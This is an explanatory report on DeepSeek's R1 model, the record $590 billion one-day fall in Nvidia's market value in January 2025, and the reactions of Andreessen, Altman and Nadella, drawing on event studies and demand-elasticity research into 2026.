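# The January 2025 market shock over Liang Wenfeng's DeepSeek-R1 and the political reactions to it

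## What did DeepSeek release, and how did its app reach the top of the US charts?

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that came close to the best American systems on tests of mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it for free. One week later, DeepSeek's phone app led Apple's US chart of free apps, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in a single day, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Over the following days, American executives and politicians, including President Donald Trump, gave their views on what these events meant.

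The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came to AI from finance. Born in 1985 to two primary school teachers in Guangdong province, he studied engineering at Zhejiang University and in 2016 co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to decide its trades. By 2019 the fund managed more than 10 billion yuan. In 2021 Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia's AI chips. High-Flyer held 10,000 of them before US controls on exporting advanced chips to China cut off its supply. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money, and the company took no outside investment until 2026.

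### The model and its price

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had introduced this type of model in September 2024 with o1-preview. DeepSeek started from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December, and trained it further on problems whose answers a program could check. The model made many attempts at each problem, and training reinforced the approaches that led to correct answers.

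R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A small routing component selects a few sub-networks out of many for each token, and the rest stay idle. This cuts the arithmetic per token to roughly an eighteenth of what the full set would need, although all 671 billion values still have to be in memory. The reduction applies both to training, the computation that produces a model, and to inference, the computation used each time it answers. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, a figure that soon circulated widely.

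In DeepSeek's technical report, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 US mathematics competition for strong school students, compared with 79.2% for the full version of OpenAI's o1. On graduate-level science questions, o1 scored higher, 75.7% to 71.5%. DeepSeek chose the tests, so these scores are decent evidence about mathematics and science questions but weaker evidence about other uses of a chatbot.

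OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers. DeepSeek made R1 an open-weight model, meaning that it published the trained parameters so that anyone could download and run them. It did so under the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence that allows users to alter the model and sell products built on it. A company in Ohio could run R1 on its own machines without paying DeepSeek or sending any data to China. (Liang and most of the press say "open source", which is looser, since DeepSeek did not publish its training data.)

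DeepSeek also sold access through an API, which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much for each. The output price matters most for reasoning models because customers pay for the written reasoning steps as well as the answer. A 1,000-token question that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would cost about 2 cents with R1 and 62 cents with o1-preview.

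Liang told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he sets prices so that newly bought equipment should pay for itself in about ten months, according to a transcript that leaked two months later. The Chinese business site Huxiu published the transcript as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026). The site warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text, and that names and numbers may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced it. A DeepSeek investor vouched for the contents in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, an article by 李 and 温 (2026) in the newspaper National Business Daily. The rule describes DeepSeek's prices in 2026, so it doesn't prove that R1 made money in January 2025, but it makes a deliberate loss seem less likely.

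### From 10 to 27 January

- 10 January, Friday: DeepSeek launched its free chat app, running on V3.
- 20 January, Monday: DeepSeek released R1 and made it available in the app. US stock exchanges stayed shut for Martin Luther King Jr. Day, and Trump took office in Washington. In Beijing, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and entrepreneurs to comment on the government's draft annual report.
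- 21 January, Tuesday: US markets reopened. Trump announced Stargate, a project to build AI data centres in the United States.
- 24 January, Friday: the app passed a million downloads, by one estimate, and stood 133rd on Google Play.
- 26 January, Sunday: the app took first place on Apple's US chart of free apps.
- 27 January, Monday: Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek, reporting a large-scale cyberattack, restricted new registrations.

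R1 had been public for four full trading days before that Monday. Over the last weekend, more people heard of the model, though it had not changed, and the app chart was the most visible sign of its growing recognition.

### What the download data show

Accounts differ by a day on when the app passed ChatGPT. The business outlet Economy Middle East, using data from the analytics firms Appfigures and Sensor Tower, reported that the app reached first place on Sunday 26 January, up from 31st a couple of days earlier. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) gave the date as Monday 27 January. Time zones probably explain the difference. Free Malaysia Today (2025) ran the Reuters report under the same title with a Beijing dateline, and Beijing is thirteen hours ahead of New York, so a Sunday afternoon in the United States is already Monday there. Sunday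 is the better date in US time.

On Google Play, the main store for Android phones, DeepSeek's app ranked 14th and was climbing fast, according to data in an Economy Middle East article, although the article's headline put it first in both stores. If the app ever led Google Play, it did so after Nvidia's shares had begun to fall.

The release of R1 and the attention it drew, rather than the app's launch on 10 January, drove most of the downloads. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025), published on 24 January, estimated more than a million downloads since launch, 60% of them from Apple's store. By Monday morning the estimate was 2.6 million across both stores, and the app was among the ten most popular free apps on Apple's store in 111 countries. Sensor Tower found that more than 80% of all downloads had come in the previous seven days.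 Combining two firms' estimates calls for some caution, but the figures imply about two million downloads in the week after R1 came out and perhaps half a million in the ten days before.

ChatGPT still had far more users than DeepSeek when DeepSeek's app topped the chart. Apple does not publish its formula, but the free chart tracks recent downloads, and an app that most interested people already have gains few new ones. ChatGPT had been on the iPhone since 2023, and in December 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had 300 million weekly users. All downloads of DeepSeek's app up to that Monday, including those by people who opened it only once, came to less than 1% of that number. The chart did show that a great many Americans wanted to try a Chinese chatbot in the same few days, which was new.

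App data such as Apple's chart also exclude use of R1 by companies that download its weights and run the model on their own servers.

It is harder to say how many people kept using the app. In the leaked transcript that 虎嗅网 published, Liang recalled a sudden rush of users around the Chinese new year holiday, which began in late January 2025. He said DeepSeek worked to keep the service running for them but did not try to retain them or earn money from them. The company could have spent heavily to compete with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for consumers, but he chose not to because he saw the consumer business as a small prize compared with what lay ahead, a sesame seed with watermelons further on. In the version that 李 and 温 printed, he added that the company had at one point not even wanted to look after these users, and that they would not be driven away.

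The founder was speaking to potential investors and gave no user numbers, so his remarks suggest only that the app kept a following with little effort from the company. Regulators also restricted the app in some countries. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to block the chatbot there, and in February South Korea's stopped new downloads.

### What Liang has said

Before R1, Liang had given two rare interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves. In the first, translated as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023), the interviewer asked why a hedge fund would want to build large AI models. Liang replied that the models had no direct connection with finance, so he had created a separate company for them. The aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the full range of human mental work. He thought this was probably one of the hardest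 things his team could attempt next.

The second interview, from July 2024, appeared in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. By then DeepSeek's V2 model had started a price war in China, in which Alibaba and Baidu cut some prices by more than 95%. Liang said the reaction had surprised him. He was relaxed about the commercial risk of publishing models openly, arguing that keeping a technology closed delays rivals only for a while. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that "Open-source is cultural, not just commercial" and that it attracts talent. He also wanted China to contribute to basic innovation after years of building on other countries' work.

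Liang told Waves in 2024 that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. He estimated that the best Chinese teams needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data.

Liang is not known to have commented publicly on the share fall as of December 2026. DeepSeek did not answer an interview request the week of the fall, according to Fidelity's news profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Liang has kept out of sight since. Feng (2026) noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that only a couple of photographs of him circulate online.

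The 2026 transcript is the fullest record of Liang's views, and *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) presents 118 edited remarks from it in English. In one, Liang recalled the rush of new users in early 2025, but he did not mention the fall in share prices in any of them. He thought Nvidia's software advantage in China was collapsing, and that the restrictions had given domestic suppliers their chance by forcing Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips. His closest remark to the sell-off was that not everyone hopes DeepSeek succeeds, because it has harmed the interests of many people, whom he did not name.

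Liang still wanted more computing power, and he told the investors that DeepSeek would buy as many chips as it could get at a reasonable price. He attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI, including the difference in talent, to computing resources. According to 李 and 温, he estimated that training a model as large as the biggest in the world would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, not counting any needed for research. DeepSeek could not afford that many chips even if it spent all 50 billion yuan of its new funding.

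He also told them that doubling DeepSeek's current prices would barely reduce the number of tokens customers used, and that cutting prices further would add little usage because everyone who wanted the service could already afford it.

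## Why did Nvidia lose about $590 billion in one day?

Nvidia makes most of the AI accelerators (chips built for AI computation) in American data centres. Its shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January 2025 and at about $118.50 the following Monday, a fall of 17%. Nvidia had about 24.5 billion shares, so a drop of roughly $24 on each cut its market value (share price multiplied by number of shares) from $3.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion. Shareholders bore this loss because their shares were now worth less, but no money left Nvidia's accounts.

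Reports of the loss range from $589 billion to $594 billion, mainly because they used two different closing prices. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, a CNBC story from that Monday, gave $118.58, which implies a loss of $589 billion. The final official price was $118.42, which implies $593 billion, the figure in Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). Rounding the number of shares accounts for the last billion or so.

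Nvidia also held the previous record. On 3 September 2024 its shares fell 9.5% after weak economic data and a disappointing sales forecast, a loss of $279 billion according to Reuters' *Nvidia suffers record $279 billion loss in market value* (2024). Meta held the record before that, with a $232 billion loss in 2022. Records in dollars partly reflect how large these companies have become. In percentage terms, 27 January was Nvidia's worst day since 16 March 2020, early in the pandemic, when a steeper fall erased far less value because the company was much smaller.

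### Who fell and who rose

Shares in three companies that generate electricity or build equipment for power stations fell by a larger percentage than Nvidia's, as Hansen and Alpert (2025) showed in *AI Stock Rout*, their review of the day for the investment research firm Morningstar. The table combines their figures with those from NBC DFW.

| Company | Main link to AI | Change on 27 January 2025 |
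|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity | −28% |
| GE Vernova | Power-station equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity, mostly nuclear | −20.8% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17% |
| Oracle | Data centres | −14% |
| Alphabet | Buys and designs chips, sells AI | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, sells AI | −2.1% |
| Meta | Buys chips, gives its models away | +1.9% |
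| Apple | Had spent little on AI | +3.3% |

The companies near the top of the table sell computing power or the electricity to run it. Cheaper AI would reduce their sales, but it would mainly save Meta money. Microsoft and Alphabet would also save on chips, but R1 competed with AI services they sold. Utilities that depended less on data centres, such as Duke Energy and Southern, ended the day higher.

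The rest of the market was fairly calm. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 1.5%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose by about 0.7%. Nvidia is one of the Dow's 30 members, but the index weights companies by share price instead of market value, so Nvidia has little effect on it.

The falls in the table may also reflect profit-taking, since many of the shares that fell furthest had also risen furthest. Nvidia had gained 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024. Vistra and Constellation were the second and tenth best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024 (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). Investors with large profits and some doubts may need only a modest reason to sell. One day's prices can't show whether they were taking profits or had really changed their minds about chips.

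### The investors' reasoning

The pessimistic case had four steps:

1. DeepSeek had trained a model close to OpenAI's best for under $6 million, using H800s, chips that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export controls.
2. Other companies could therefore get similar results with far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.
3. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and the rest would then cut their capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets, which here means chiefly data centres and chips.
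4. Much of that expenditure is Nvidia's revenue, so Nvidia's future profits would be lower, and a share is worth less when investors expect less profit from it.

The price could fall by 17% without investors being convinced of all this. If they saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's future profits would be half what they had previously forecast, and no change otherwise, their expected profits for the company would fall by a third of 50%, or about 17%.

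Several analysts rejected the argument the same day, mostly at the third step. Cantor, an investment bank, described "great angst as to the impact for compute demand" among investors, but thought progress in AI would increase the industry's demand for computing power. It told clients to buy Nvidia. Brian Colello of Morningstar expected the big technology companies to keep buying every chip they could get, because demand still exceeded supply. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush, quoted by McKenna, argued instead that a good chatbot was a much smaller achievement than the infrastructure American companies had built, and that no major US company would build on DeepSeek.

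Colello kept Morningstar's estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. By that estimate, the shares were about 10% too expensive on Friday and 9% too cheap on Monday, so even an analyst who disagreed with the sell-off thought part of the fall was justified.

### What the $5.576 million paid for

The figure of under $6 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, R1's base model. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This is what one successful training run would have cost with rented chips. As DeepSeek stated in the report, the figure excludes the earlier research and experiments that led to the design. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips.

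The figure also excluded the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a later account in *Nature* that put the computing cost of that stage at about $294,000. Adding this to the V3 figure gives about $5.87 million, still under $6 million.

A fair comparison for V3's cost is with other single training runs. Stanford University's AI Index, which Taboga also cites, estimated computing costs of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Llama is the most useful of the three because Meta released it only five months before V3, and it cost about 30 times as much. Much of that gap arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion and so needs about one-eleventh of the arithmetic.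 The saving was large, and at least part of it came from a design that other companies could copy.

The comparison that drove down Nvidia's shares was an unfair one, between $6 million and the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centres. Those data centres also serve customers and run experiments, many of which fail. DeepSeek had such costs too. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, estimated on 31 January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, at least 90 times the training figure. The estimate is based on chip counts that DeepSeek has not confirmed, and it could be far off. But even the 10,000 Nvidia chips that High-Flyer was known to hold cost far more than $6 million.

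Taboga notes that the figure for DeepSeek's training cost relied mostly on the company's own claim. The cost of running R1 was easier to check, because anyone could rent accelerators and measure what it cost to answer a question. Competition between companies that ran R1 this way would limit what DeepSeek or anyone else could charge.

The first step of the investors' argument therefore holds in a narrower form. DeepSeek showed that a company that already had chips, experienced staff and a tested design could train a very good model cheaply, but it did not show that a company could acquire those things for $6 million.

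### Why the fall came a week after R1

Nvidia's shares fell a week after DeepSeek released R1 and a month after it published the $5.576 million figure, although share prices are supposed to respond to public information within minutes.

One explanation is that DeepSeek's app reached first place on Apple's US chart on the Sunday before the sell-off. The ranking made the model hard to ignore and suggested that ordinary people found it good enough to try. But it was a poor reason to sell Nvidia shares, because download numbers don't measure training costs and every new user adds to the computation needed for inference.

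Taboga attributes the market's delayed reaction to the days it took for adoption data and outside analyses of R1 to appear. This makes sense because the model's test scores and costs came from DeepSeek, the company selling it. Specialists could run R1 themselves during the week, and fund managers could then read their findings.

An essay shared among investors may also have contributed to the fall. On Saturday 25 January, Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge-fund analyst, published *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, which argued that rival chips, new software and DeepSeek's efficiency all threatened Nvidia's profit margins. It spread widely on social media before markets opened on Monday, but the timing of the fall is equally consistent with DeepSeek's app or the press coverage having caused it.

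Other news may have hidden the effect at first. Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project on 21 January, which was good news for chipmakers, and Nvidia overtook Apple that week as the world's most valuable listed company. But Nvidia's shares fell about 3% that Friday, so some investors were probably selling before the app reached the top of the download charts.

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) plots American Google searches for "DeepSeek", which jumped on the day R1 came out, climbed through the week and peaked on 28 January, the day after the crash. Interest was building well before the crash, but the later peak means that the fall in prices caused some of the attention. Most likely, specialists understood R1 early and most investors noticed it over the weekend before the crash, when they could read about it but couldn't trade. Nobody has measured how much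 each of these influences contributed.

### What the event studies found

An event study examines how share prices move around a piece of news. The simplest kind reports how far prices moved. A more careful kind calculates the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that a statistical model of the wider market does not predict. If a share normally moves one and a half times as much as the market, and the market falls 2%, the model predicts that the share will fall 3%. If the share actually falls 10%, its abnormal return is −7%.

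Zhao, a doctoral researcher at Singapore Management University, used this second method in a preliminary draft from July 2025. The model had three factors: the return on the whole market, and the differences in returns between small and large companies and between companies whose shares are cheap and expensive relative to their accounting value. Zhao added up each company's abnormal returns over six trading days, from 21 to 28 January.

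Zhao mainly examined whether companies that use generative AI gained from R1. To measure exposure, Zhao counted AI-related keywords in American companies' conference calls with investors in 2023 and 2024. The typical company had used none, so "high exposure" means little more than having mentioned the subject. The 733 high-exposure companies did 1.2% better than the others, a gain worth about $200 billion in total. The gain was larger for companies short of money and for those with sensitive information to protect, as one would expect if R1 appealed to them because they could run it cheaply on their own machines.

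Zhao examined AI developers and their hardware suppliers separately from that sample. Their abnormal return averaged −4.6%. The loss is much smaller than Nvidia's 17% fall because the group contains many other companies and the window includes several better days, including the day after Stargate was announced and the partial recovery on 28 January.

The result for users held up in two placebo tests. Zhao found no significant effect when sorting companies by how often they had discussed tariffs, or when using the six days before the release. Still, the 1.2% gain is relative to low-exposure companies, so high-exposure companies could have lost value too. An effect of that size is also hard to isolate in a single week that included a new president's first days in office.

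Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. K3 came third on a widely used index of AI capability. It was close to the best American models, as R1 had been, but it was not cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Running all the index's tests cost 29% less with K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1's prices had been about a twenty-seventh of o1-preview's.

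| Change in price | R1 (24 to 27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15 to 17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but chipmakers lost the most after R1, while the heaviest losses after K3 were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that, like Moonshot, mainly develop models. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, and K3 as news that one more company could supply a top model at the going price. K3 did not cause a similar fall in Nvidia's shares, which suggests that the arrival of a strong Chinese model was not enough to explain the fall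 after R1.

These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against reading them as effects of the two releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Other news could have pushed prices either way, so the models' effects could have been larger or smaller than these figures.

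The comparison supports the cost explanation but does not prove it, for two further reasons. Investors in 2026 had already seen chip sales keep growing after one sell-off over a Chinese model, so they might have reacted little even if K3 had been cheap. Zhipu and MiniMax also had no share prices in January 2025, so it is impossible to tell whether R1 would have hurt them too.

### Nvidia's shares since

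Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day but did not fully recover until June 2025, partly because Trump's tariffs sent them below $100 in April. The quick rebound is therefore weak evidence that investors had simply panicked. Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion in July 2025 and the first worth $5 trillion that October. Phillips (2026) reports in *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe* that the highest close was $239.24, on 6 October 2026. That was double the closing price on 27 January 2025.

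Then the shares fell again, much further than they had over DeepSeek. Investors doubted that spending on AI could last, credit was tightening, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. No single day broke the dollar record, but three came to mind as candidates at the time:

- On 5 November the shares dropped 9.26% to $181.60, as Sen (2026), in *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*, reported. With about 24.2 billion shares, that is a loss of roughly $450 billion.
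- On 12 November, when Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, they fell as much as 14% at the open, which would have roughly matched the record. They closed only 4.34% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026), a loss of about $180 billion.
- On 20 November they fell 14% after Reuters reported that the US financial regulator was examining Nvidia's accounting. The loss was about $490 billion.

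No earlier day can have beaten the record either. Sen describes Nvidia's fall on 5 November as its sharpest since DeepSeek, and the same percentage fall from the all-time high would have cost about $535 billion. The largest one-day loss at any other company through January 2026 was Microsoft's $357 billion on 29 January 2026.

By the close on 20 November, Nvidia was 47.5% below its October peak (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). That puts the price at about $126, lower than on the Friday before the DeepSeek shock, even though the company had just reported quarterly revenue above $100 billion for the first time. The following Monday, the board reinstated Huang and the shares jumped 33% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*). That one-day gain, about $1 trillion, was far larger than the loss over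 DeepSeek. The shares did not keep all of that gain and were still down by about a quarter for the month (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*).

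## How did Andreessen, Altman and Nadella respond, and were they right?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all posted about R1 on 26 or 27 January 2025, and each had a financial stake in how people interpreted the news. Nadella predicted that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it. Use has since grown enormously, though nobody has shown how much of the growth came from lower costs. Altman promised better models, and OpenAI delivered them, but its lead shrank. Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, which described R1's standing poorly but predicted Americans' reaction somewhat better.

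### Andreessen: "AI's Sputnik moment"

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI start-ups. On Sunday 26 January, the day before Nvidia's shares fell, he posted "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, 2025).

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and did little except send radio beeps. It alarmed Americans because their rival had reached orbit first, and because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In a confidential report, the White House worried that American prestige had "sustained a severe blow", according to Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*. Congress created NASA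 the following year, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

The Sputnik comparison implies that China had overtaken the United States in an important technology, and that Americans should respond with a great national effort. Andreessen wrote only one sentence, so it is unclear how much of this he meant. Five days later his colleague Alex Rampell set out a fuller version in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), which the firm republished on its website. Rampell wanted open models and light regulation, whereas the United States had responded to Sputnik with a federal spending programme. He argued that the Biden administration had discouraged open models for fear that China would copy them, and that American companies were now trying to copy a Chinese one.

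That position suited Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Hippocratic AI and Eve, two of Rampell's examples of companies that would benefit. They build medical and legal products on other companies' models, so cheaper models cut their costs.

Critics of the analogy pointed out that, unlike Sputnik, R1 was not the first of its kind, since OpenAI already had a reasoning model about as good. Malik thought R1 was no technical advance on existing American models and that its importance lay in its cost. Malik also cited an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In the audit, DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims in response to 30% of the questions and gave no answer to 53%, compared with 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. Malik attributed the higher rate of non-answers largely to Chinese censorship. The audit is fair evidence about the app, but weak evidence about R1's ability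 in mathematics and programming, where it was strongest.

DeepSeek also published its model, while the Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret. American engineers could run R1 on the day it came out and read how DeepSeek had trained it, so rivals immediately had access to much of what might have given DeepSeek a lead. Rampell noted that a rocket takes a year to replace, while software can be copied instantly, but thought the Sputnik analogy probably understated the event because AI would end up in almost every kind of work.

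The best reply to the critics is that Sputnik did not reveal a large Soviet lead either. The United States was already close to reaching orbit in 1957 and launched its own satellite less than four months later. Looking back a year after R1 in *DeepSought*, Siegler (2026) argues that Sputnik mattered because it spurred on Americans who could have moved faster. R1 could have had the same effect without being ahead of American models.

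By that test the results are mixed. Siegler called the episode "more of a hiccup" and noted that DeepSeek's app had dropped out of the top 500 on Apple's US chart. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that there had been "a massive overreaction in the West", and put Chinese developers about six months behind. American companies did spend vast sums on AI in 2025, but they had planned to before R1 drew much attention. Trump had announced the Stargate project, with a target of $500 billion, five days before Andreessen's post.

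R1 had a clearer effect on open-weight models. Siegler credits DeepSeek with helping China take the lead in them, and several American companies released more of their own. Google had started releasing them in 2024, so R1 cannot explain the whole trend, but OpenAI's shift toward them came soon after R1.

### Altman: "we will obviously deliver much better models"

Altman responded late on Monday 27 January, after US markets had closed. He called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He said having a new competitor was "legit invigorating" and that OpenAI would deliver much better models and "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward.

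OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later. It had said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January, so the release was on schedule and not an example of the promised acceleration. The larger o3, which was supposed to follow soon afterwards, came out in April. OpenAI may have brought forward other products, such as the research tool it launched on 2 February, but it had not previously published release dates for them that would allow a comparison.

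Altman largely kept his promise of better models. At its highest setting, o3-mini solved 87.3% of the 2024 competition problems on which R1 had scored 79.8%, and it also did better on graduate-level science questions. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens, twice R1's price but less than a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1. OpenAI also gave it to free ChatGPT users, who had not previously had a reasoning model.

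OpenAI's lead didn't last long, though. The full o3 reached 91.6% on the same competition in April, and DeepSeek's updated R1 nearly matched it in May with 91.4%. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, Altman had said OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years.

In the same session, someone asked whether OpenAI would publish model weights. Altman said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the top priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Given the timing of Altman's remark, DeepSeek probably had some influence. But by August Alibaba and Moonshot had also released strong open models, so OpenAI was responding to more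 than R1.

A company can publish a model's weights without losing its business. Taboga compares OpenAI's move with what software companies did after free software spread in the 1990s. Microsoft was at first hostile to Linux, the free operating system, but later made money by running it for customers in its data centres. An AI company can likewise give away one model and charge for better ones, or for the tools and computing that customers need to use the free one.

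In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by about 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, below R1's original $2.19. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient systems. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) added that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

Altman also wrote, in follow-up posts collected in Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025), that "more compute is more important now than ever before" and that the world would want to use "a LOT" of AI. He had a financial reason to say so. OpenAI was a partner in Stargate, then six days old, and two months later it announced a $40 billion funding round. Investors who believed that a top model cost $6 million would have questioned the need for so much money.

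Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" the same day and argued, more specifically, that inference requires large numbers of its chips. The argument was self-serving but technically sound. Reasoning models write so much before they answer that a company can save on training and still need many chips to serve its customers. But R1 also needed less computation per token, so Nvidia's sales would grow only if extra use outweighed that saving, the possibility Nadella had in mind.

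### Nadella: "Jevons paradox strikes again!"

Nadella had praised R1 before the shares fell. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, he called the model "super impressive" and stressed how little computing it needed. He added, "We should take the developments out of China very, very seriously" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*).

On 27 January Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, its use would "skyrocket", making it "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America analysts made the same argument to clients the next day.

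Nadella expanded on this in Microsoft's earnings call on 29 January. He said DeepSeek had "some real innovation", others would adopt its methods, and lower token prices would let people consume more AI and developers write more apps. Dyos (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks the DeepSeek drama is ‘all good news’*, quotes him as saying this was "all good news" for a hyperscaler, a company that rents out computing from enormous data centres.

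Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in data centres, and Nadella wanted investors to believe that those centres would stay busy, as the economics blog Digitopoly points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*. He was also better placed than Altman to welcome a cheap competitor, because Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI but could earn money by running anyone's model. On the day of the earnings call, Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers.

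### The coal argument and its condition

In 1865, many people feared that Britain would run out of coal, and optimists expected better steam engines to save it. The English economist William Stanley Jevons replied that an engine that burned less coal would make each turn of a wheel cheaper, so factories would find more uses for turning wheels and buy more engines. The extra use would offset at least part of the saving and could exceed it, in which case better engines would increase the total amount of coal burned. When the argument is applied to AI, chips correspond to coal and answers to turns of a wheel.

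Whether total use of the resource rises depends on how strongly people respond to price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *e*. Suppose that the cost per unit of use falls by a factor *k*, that suppliers pass on the whole saving, and that the elasticity stays constant. Use then grows by a factor of *k*^*e*. Each unit needs only 1/*k* as much of the resource, so total resource use changes by a factor of *k*^(*e*−1). It rises only if *e* is greater than 1. For a tenfold fall in cost:

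| Elasticity *e* | Use of AI | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | Half as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | The same |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Twice as much |

Use grows a lot in all three rows, so "use will skyrocket" is a much weaker claim than "Nvidia will sell more chips". Nadella made only the first claim, but the name of the paradox and the day he invoked it suggested the second.

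Researchers have tried to measure the elasticity with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with a 10% lower price was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of less than 0.1. But this compares different models, and expensive ones are often better, which hides much of the effect of price.

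Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by comparing companies that sold access to the same open-weight model at different prices. Their preferred estimate of the elasticity was 1.11. Taken at face value, that would mean a tenfold fall in cost raised total computing by about 29%. However, customers who switch from one seller of a model to another add nothing to total use, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower, and probably below 1. The researchers concluded that their results were evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. Two of the four worked at Microsoft, so they had no obvious reason to undermine Nadella's prediction. They left open the possibility of a long-run effect, because companies may take years to learn how to use cheap AI.

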